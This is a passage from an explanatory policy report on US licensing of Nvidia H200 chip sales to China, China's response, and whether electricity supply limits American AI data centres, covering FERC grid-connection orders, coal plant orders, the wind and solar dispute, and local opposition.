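An H200 costs several times that. At a rough price of $30,000, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 of them, which suggests that Nvidia had not yet sold most of the Hong Kong chips. This is consistent with the August report that Nvidia held around 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers. Adding the 80,000 sold gives 580,000, close to both the stockpile and the number approved. The match may be a coincidence, because the August report does not establish where Nvidia was keeping its stock.

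Beijing had told buyers to keep most of the H200s they were allowed to buy off the mainland and directed them to Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run so many. A megawatt can power about 758 H200s, so 600,000 would need nearly 800 megawatts.

### Has China become dependent?

Sacks himself told Bloomberg in December 2025, within days of Trump's announcement, that China was rejecting the H200, apparently because it wanted to be independent in semiconductors. He was largely right. China's main planning agency insisted on approving each purchase, and Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero.

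In July 2026, The Information reported, Beijing relented and told companies that they could buy a limited number of H200s to train models, probably fewer than 200,000 in all, but should favour Chinese processors for inference. This is nearly the opposite of what Sacks and Lutnick wanted, because China gets American chips for training, where they do most to close the gap between its models and American ones, while Huawei keeps the steady business of running those models for customers.

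Chinese companies would buy more if they could. By the end of October an eight-chip H200 server cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland, about three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker graphics card that complies with American export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion. These orders are the best evidence for the dependence argument, because they show that three of China's largest technology firms still wanted Nvidia hardware after more than a year of official discouragement. The cards may not all be delivered, though, since Chinese regulators told companies in September 2025 to stop buying an earlier card in the same line.

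Huang still argues that American restrictions help Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagrees and would sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them. The H200 episode counts against Huang's argument, because Beijing protected Huawei's market even though Washington had offered to sell.

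It is also doubtful that the H200 could have taken many sales from Huawei. David Feith, a former Trump official, writes for the Hudson Institute that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach seventeen times by 2027. He adds that Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950PR, still lags Nvidia's H100 from 2022. As long as Huawei can sell every chip it makes, an imported H200 adds to China's compute without displacing a Huawei chip.

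### Objections in Congress

Moolenaar warned after the December announcement that China would copy Nvidia's technology, mass-produce it and try to drive the company out of business. He had earlier proposed limiting China's total AI compute to a tenth of America's. FDD opposes even limited sales and cites the Houston smuggling case.

Mast objects to the buyers. His House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) points out that BIS approved sales to firms the Pentagon calls Chinese military companies, including Alibaba and Tencent. It also accuses Nvidia of asking to work through "possible chip-smuggling fronts".

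The Pentagon list does not itself prohibit chip exports, and the January rule uses a separate legal definition of a military end user. Some of the buyers were added to the list only after BIS had cleared their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Tencent was already on the list by then, having been added in January 2025.

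Kessler defended the rule in January by saying that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology", and BIS pointed to the screening and testing conditions. In July he answered that only a "very small quantity" of chips had reached the mainland and Hong Kong, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. That was accurate, but it is a weak defence of the licensing policy, because his agency had approved hundreds of thousands of chips and it was Beijing that was holding them back.

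Mast's AI Overwatch Act would treat exports of the chips to China much like arms sales, giving committees in both houses 30 days to review a licence and Congress a chance to block it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the bill overwhelmingly in January 2026. Sacks opposed it and endorsed a social media post that blamed the bill on "Never Trumpers" and former Obama and Biden staff.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day Mast released the records. They did not resolve their disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng (2026), *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), and the summit produced no new agreement on advanced technology. Two weeks later, senators from both parties questioned Huang about smuggling and Megaspeed. Elizabeth Warren, the Senate Banking Committee's senior Democrat, asked why the government had let him put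 national security at risk (Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The committee cannot revoke a licence, and neither the summit nor the hearing led to an announced change to the January rule.

### How much the sales could matter

In Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published the day before the hearing, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds compare two policies. They measure the gap between compute installed in the United States and all compute available to Chinese firms, including compute rented abroad.

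Under the transactional policy, Trump lets Chinese companies rent American compute through the big US cloud providers. The American lead peaks at seven times in 2027 and then shrinks. Under strict enforcement, Washington polices remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, which doubles the 2027 lead from six times to twelve. By 2030 the result depends heavily on how well China expands its own chip production:

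| US lead in compute, 2030 | China's chip production disappoints | China's chip production grows fast |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

Only one of the four outcomes would meet Moolenaar's target of holding China to a tenth of American compute. The figures also do not isolate the effect of the H200, because strict enforcement combines withdrawing the licences with action on rentals and smuggling. Smuggling may well be the larger channel. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips totalling more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China, nearly twice what the whole Hong Kong stockpile would draw. Rhodium thinks either policy would first require closing the smuggling and unregulated rental routes.

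The table can also be used to test the claim that controls backfire. If Huang is right that strict enforcement would make Chinese production take off, the United States would still end up with a fivefold lead in compute, the same as if it had kept selling and Chinese production had disappointed. If Chinese production would have grown fast in any case, enforcement raises the lead from threefold to fivefold. On Rhodium's numbers, then, enforcement never leaves the United States with a smaller lead, though American companies lose sales in China. Rhodium thinks an inconsistent mix of enforcement and sales is most likely, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifting influence within the White House will keep Washington from committing to either.

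## Is electricity the constraint officials say it is, and what have they done about it?

Unlike Chinese developers, who are short of advanced chips, American developers can buy Nvidia's best, but officials worry that they will not find enough electricity to run them. At the Amazon Web Services summit in June 2025, Sacks said power was the one area where China has an advantage. He said the American grid had been "more or less flat" for a decade while China had doubled its own, according to MeriTalk. He wanted the United States to have far more compute than China, and said this was "really about permitting and power generation".

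Burgum made the same case before the administration took office, warning at his Senate confirmation hearing on 16 January 2025 that the country could lose the AI competition without more always-on power, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Needs More Electricity to Win AI Race, Says Trump Energy Czar* (2025). By May he was saying that "China is winning on electricity", The Washington Times (2025) reported. In July he said the two existential threats were an Iranian nuclear weapon and losing the AI arms race, not climate change.

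Wright made this argument most fully in three speeches in early 2025. On 20 February he told CPAC, a conservative conference, that "tremendous energy production" was the only way to win in AI (Department of Energy, *U.S. Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Delivers Remarks at CPAC*, 2025). On 28 February he said "We're at the start of a new Manhattan Project" at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the wartime atomic bomb project had enriched uranium (Department of Energy, *Secretary Wright Leads AI Collaboration Event from Oak Ridge National Lab*, 2025). On 10 March he told an energy conference in Houston that AI is a manufacturing industry that turns electricity into intelligence, and that "the more energy invested, the more intelligence produced" (Department of Energy, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Delivers Keynote Remarks at CERAWeek 2025*, 2025).

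The Manhattan Project comparison is loose, because the government funded and ran that project, while private companies are building the data centres. Wright's account of electricity and intelligence is more accurate. Chips do more work per kilowatt-hour each year, but developers' demand for compute has grown faster. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that hardware efficiency improves by roughly 40 percent a year, while the power needed to train the leading models was doubling annually as of 2025.

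### What slows a data centre

The Nvidia chips that BIS had approved for China by May 2026 give a sense of scale. If all were H200s, which draw up to 700 watts each, the chips alone would need:

579,868 × 700 W ≈ 406 MW

The rest of the server equipment raises the total to around 740 megawatts, and cooling could take it to 900, about the output of a nuclear reactor. Running all year, the chips would use nearly 8 billion kilowatt-hours, less than 0.1 percent of China's electricity generation and about 0.2 percent of that of the United States. Either country could spare that much, but it would be hard to deliver it to a few sites, at all hours, by the time the chips arrive.

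Works in Progress argues that the United States has no energy shortage and that the bottleneck is connecting new data centres to the grid. A developer first applies to a utility or grid operator for this connection, called interconnection. Engineers then model whether the lines and substations can carry the extra load and whether enough power plants will be available at peak hours. If not, the developer may have to wait for new equipment. Wright has said that such studies take years and that AI could cut them to "weeks or hours", according to NVIDIA's *Powering the Next American Century*.

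Building the equipment takes longer. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, cite an International Energy Agency estimate that a transmission line takes four to eight years to build in advanced economies. Waiting times for critical grid components have doubled in three years. The United States also imports many of its transformers, including some from China. Epoch AI finds that the record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, the largest site's capacity would grow about 28-fold in four years, the minimum time in the agency's estimate for a transmission line.

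Some companies avoid the wait by building their own power plants, but gas turbines are scarce too. Taylor and Reolfi (2026), in *An Inflection Point for the U.S. Power Sector*, a brief for the Environmental Defense Fund, list turbine supply as an obstacle to new gas plants. They add that nobody knows how much of the forecast demand from data centres will materialise. Developers often apply to several utilities for one project, so applications overstate what they will build.

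Permits add delay at every level of government. Wright told CPAC that it had become very hard to build something in America and "very easy to stop something". But a data centre on private land needs most of its approvals from its state, county and utility, and he has little authority over them.

### Emergency powers, permits and federal land

Trump declared a national energy emergency on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. Burgum later said Trump did so "in large part" to secure enough power to win the AI arms race (Wegmann, *Doug Burgum Warns Whoever Wins AI Race 'Controls The World'*). In the order, Trump directed agencies to use emergency powers to speed up energy projects. It defined energy to include oil, gas, coal, uranium, hydropower and geothermal heat, but not wind or solar. Burgum's department then cut its target time for a full environmental review of qualifying projects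 to about 28 days.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 devoted one of its three chapters to infrastructure. It called for exemptions from environmental review, data centres on federal land, faster grid connections for power plants that can run on demand, and measures to stop plants from closing too early. US electricity generation more than doubled between 1975 and 2005 before levelling off, so the plan's statement that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s is wrong for electricity.

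On the day the plan came out, Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for data centres that add more than 100 megawatts of demand or cost at least $500 million, along with their power lines, gas turbines and other equipment. The order matters most where a project uses federal land, affects protected waters or takes federal money. Seven months later, Babin, the Republican chairman of the House science committee, held a hearing on federal permitting challenges for data centres.

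The order also revoked one that Biden had signed in January 2025, which had likewise offered federal sites for AI data centres but tied them to clean power. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its own sites: Oak Ridge, Idaho National Laboratory, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina. It has a year left to meet its goal of having data centres running on its land by the end of 2027. Building on federal land avoids zoning disputes, but the data centres still need a power supply. Wright wants to develop nuclear power at Oak Ridge partly to provide it, WPLN reported, but new reactors are unlikely to be ready by 2027.

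### Keeping old plants open

Wright's quickest tool is section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which lets him order a power plant to run in an emergency, usually for 90 days at a time. In May 2025 he used it on the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan, eight days before its owner planned to close it. He has renewed the order repeatedly and issued similar ones for other plants. In June 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) was promoting its decision to keep coal plants in Indiana open, which it said would "minimize electricity costs".

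Campbell's owner, Consumers Energy, reported that keeping the plant running had cost a net $80 million by the end of September 2025. Customers across several states share that cost. The orders preserve capacity that the grid might need when supply is tightest, but they cannot meet growing demand because they only keep existing plants open.

### Did federal regulators speed up connections?

The measure with the widest potential reach was a proposal for federal rules on connecting large electricity users to the grid. In a letter on 23 October 2025, Wright (2025) asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the independent agency that regulates interstate power lines, to write the rules and take final action by 30 April 2026. The proposal covered users above 20 megawatts and relied on a seldom-used power to propose rules to the commission, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Administration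 Tees up Major Expansion of FERC Jurisdiction Over Large-Load Interconnections* (2025). States have traditionally handled these connections, so the proposal would have moved authority to the federal government.

FERC did not meet his deadline. In April it issued an *Order Regarding Intent to Act* (2026), which agreed that reform was urgent but changed no rules. On 18 June it ordered the country's six federally regulated grid operators to justify their rules for large users within 60 days or propose new ones. FERC told them to address five subjects:

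- faster applications and studies
- protection against shifting transmission costs onto other customers
- data centres that share a site with a power plant
- new services for users that can cut their demand when the grid is strained
- joint studies of data centres and the plants built to serve them

Wright applauded, but he did not get the national rule he wanted. *FERC Orders Revisions Of Data Center Grid Access Policies* describes the commission as "eschewing" it (Goldberg, 2026). FERC had some reason to, because the six regions plan their grids differently and a rule that took over the states' role would have invited lawsuits. One commissioner, David LaCerte, warned that FERC would dictate solutions if the operators failed to find them (Howland, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*, 2026).

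In October FERC rejected most of a plan from PJM, the largest grid operator, which serves 13 states and Washington, DC. PJM wanted to be able to cut power to large users that had not brought matching new generation. The commission said the plan intruded on state authority and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland's *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan* (2026).

The major operators filed proposals on 16 November. PJM proposed studying new power plants and new large users together in a one-year review (Howland, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, 2026). That would be a real improvement on a process that takes several years, but the proposals are too recent for anyone to have been connected under them. The June orders also do not cover utilities outside the six regions, as Linklaters notes, or most of Texas, which runs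 its own grid and leads the country in planned power plants.

### How large is China's advantage?

| | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generated in 2025 | 10.6 trillion kWh | about 4.4 trillion kWh |
| Capacity added in 2025 | more than 450 GW | 53 GW |
| Planned additions | 1,500 GW in 2026–2030 | 86 GW in 2026 |

The Chinese figures come from Yew and Wen, who write that China added more than three times France's entire capacity in 2025. France has about 150 gigawatts. The American capacity figures come from *New U.S. electric generating capacity expected to reach a record high* (2026), by the EIA, the Energy Department's statistics agency. They slightly overstate American generating capacity because they include batteries, which store electricity but don't generate it.

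Sacks was broadly right about the trend. China's electricity output has risen by roughly 80 percent in a decade, from about 5.8 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2015, and its capacity has more than doubled. American output grew by less than a tenth over the same period.

But most of China's electricity goes to factories, homes and offices, and a surplus in one province does not help a data centre in another. Yicai Global's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say* reported in November 2026 that Chinese experts want data centres to shift non-urgent work to hours when renewable power is plentiful, because computing is putting mounting pressure on the grid.

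For the United States, whether domestic supply can keep up with AI matters more than China's total. CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* estimates that AI could add 83.7 gigawatts of demand to the American grid by 2030 in its most aggressive scenario. Running around the clock, that demand would use about a sixth of the electricity the country now generates. The paper projects that financing and chip production will be manageable, which leaves power as the hardest of the three constraints it examines.

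Epoch AI has argued that power is a manageable cost for American developers, and a rough calculation supports it. According to Asterisk's *Can We Build a Five Gigawatt Data Center?*, a one-gigawatt centre costs about $10 billion for the facility and $20 billion for the chips. At 8 cents a kilowatt-hour, roughly an industrial price, a year's electricity costs:

1,000,000 kW × 8,760 hours × $0.08 ≈ $0.7 billion

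The chips and the building cost about $4.7 billion a year if the chips are paid off over five years and the building over fifteen. Doubling the price of power would raise the total annual cost by only about an eighth. Leaving the chips idle for a year would waste $4 billion, so a developer can afford expensive gas generators or batteries that get the site running sooner.

The officials are therefore right that power can constrain American data centres, mainly by delaying them. Developers can shorten some waits by paying for on-site generation or a site with a spare connection, but they cannot buy a transformer if no factory has the capacity to make it in time. Wright's FERC proposal addressed these delays more directly than his promises of greater energy production, though it has yet to produce results.

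### The dispute over wind and solar

The administration has worked against wind and solar, two of the quickest ways to add power, even though officials say electricity is scarce. Trump's July 2025 budget law ends tax credits for wind and solar projects that start construction after 4 July 2026, unless they are running by the end of 2027. Burgum's department required his own office to review its wind and solar permits. In August 2025 it halted work on Revolution Wind, a mostly finished wind farm off Rhode Island, but a judge let work resume a month later. In *Trump’s Plan to Sabotage America’s AI Race*, the campaign group Climate Power accuses officials of "gutting" the cheapest and fastest sources of power for data centres.

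Wright replies that wind and solar make the grid worse. In Houston he said that wherever they had grown significantly, prices had risen and stability had fallen. He added that they supply only about 3 percent of the world's primary energy. Burgum also objects to what he calls "heavily tax-subsidized intermittent sources", according to the Washington Examiner's *Losing AI race to China is a bigger threat than global warming*.

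The reliability problem is real, because data centres need power at night, when solar panels produce none. Wright's other claims are weaker. Primary energy figures include fuel for cars and furnaces, so they are of little use to a data centre operator. Wind and solar supply about a sixth of American electricity. Texas generates more wind power than any other state and has built solar very quickly, yet its electricity costs less than the national average.

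Developers have mostly ignored the officials' preference. Solar, batteries and wind make up 93 percent of the capacity they planned to add in 2026, and gas about 7 percent. In the first half of the year they brought 11,458 megawatts of large solar plants and 8,207 megawatts of batteries into service, compared with 2,707 megawatts of fossil-fuel plants, according to Goodlede's *Utility-Scale Solar Led US Power Plant Additions in First Half of 2026*.

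Capacity overstates solar's contribution, as Foley & Lardner points out, because a gas plant runs for many more hours. An American solar plant averages about 24 percent of its maximum output and an efficient gas plant about 60 percent. Even so, the additions planned for 2026 favour solar:

Solar: 43.4 GW × 0.24 ≈ 10.4 GW on average

Gas: 6.3 GW × 0.60 ≈ 3.8 GW on average

This year's building is partly a rush to qualify for expiring tax credits, so it does not prove that the policy is harmless. Taylor and Reolfi find that, over the longer term, planned gas projects would generate about as much electricity as planned wind and solar. They also find that developers cancelled 4.7 percent of planned clean capacity in 2025, compared with 2.9 percent of planned fossil fuel capacity. China, which the officials want to catch up with, aims to get two thirds of its new capacity by 2030 from renewable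 sources.

### Household bills and local votes

Wright promised to expand supply while pushing prices down. Fortune (2025) reported that by the summer of 2025 data centres had added at least $15 a month to a typical household's bill in Ohio. Ohio is in PJM's territory, where utilities pay power plants in advance to be available at peak times. PJM bases those payments on demand forecasts, and the price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for the year starting June 2024 to about $270 for the next.

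ITIF's *Five Concerns About AI Data Centers, and What to Do About Them* (2026) explains that under such rules a forecast can raise bills before anyone builds a data centre. The same forecast doesn't have this effect in regions that pay plants only for the electricity they deliver. Wright said at an Nvidia event that data centres need not raise prices, because they bring more generation. This can be true where the grid has spare capacity, since a large new customer helps pay for existing lines. It is much less likely where the customer adds to peak demand.

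In early 2026 the administration and 13 governors from both parties pressed PJM to hold an auction in which technology companies would bid for 15-year contracts to build power plants, according to Fortune. The aim was to shift the plants' cost from households to data centres. Trump also announced a pledge that large technology companies would cover AI's power costs. Sacks promoted on-site power that January as a way to protect residential bills, and warned that halting construction could leave the country behind China (Shortform). But state regulators set household rates, and FERC's June orders explicitly leave it to them to protect households from data centres' costs.

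Public support for data centres fell sharply. In August 2025, a poll by the news site Heatmap found voters evenly split on having one near them. By May 2026, 71 percent were opposed and 21 percent in favour, according to *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role* (Masley, 2026). Masley finds weak evidence for the claim, made by some supporters of data centres, that Chinese influence is to blame for the backlash, and describes bot farms that reached few people.

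New York went further in July 2026, pausing some environmental permits for large new data centres for up to a year. Projects there had requested grid connections for nearly 12 gigawatts, according to *The battle for megawatts* (2026), an investor's argument against such limits. In Texas, where developers have planned more new power than anywhere else, Democrat Gina Hinojosa won the governorship in November. DIGITIMES's *China's AI data center catch-up hinges on three US policy scenarios* (2026) describes her victory as adding uncertainty for projects already delayed by grid connections and environmental reviews.

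On 3 November, voters sided against the industry in nearly every local ballot measure on data centres, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), which cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in ten states. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that opponents complained of utility bills, water use and air pollution, and that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Federal permitting orders do not override local zoning, so a town can vote down a project that the federal government has approved.
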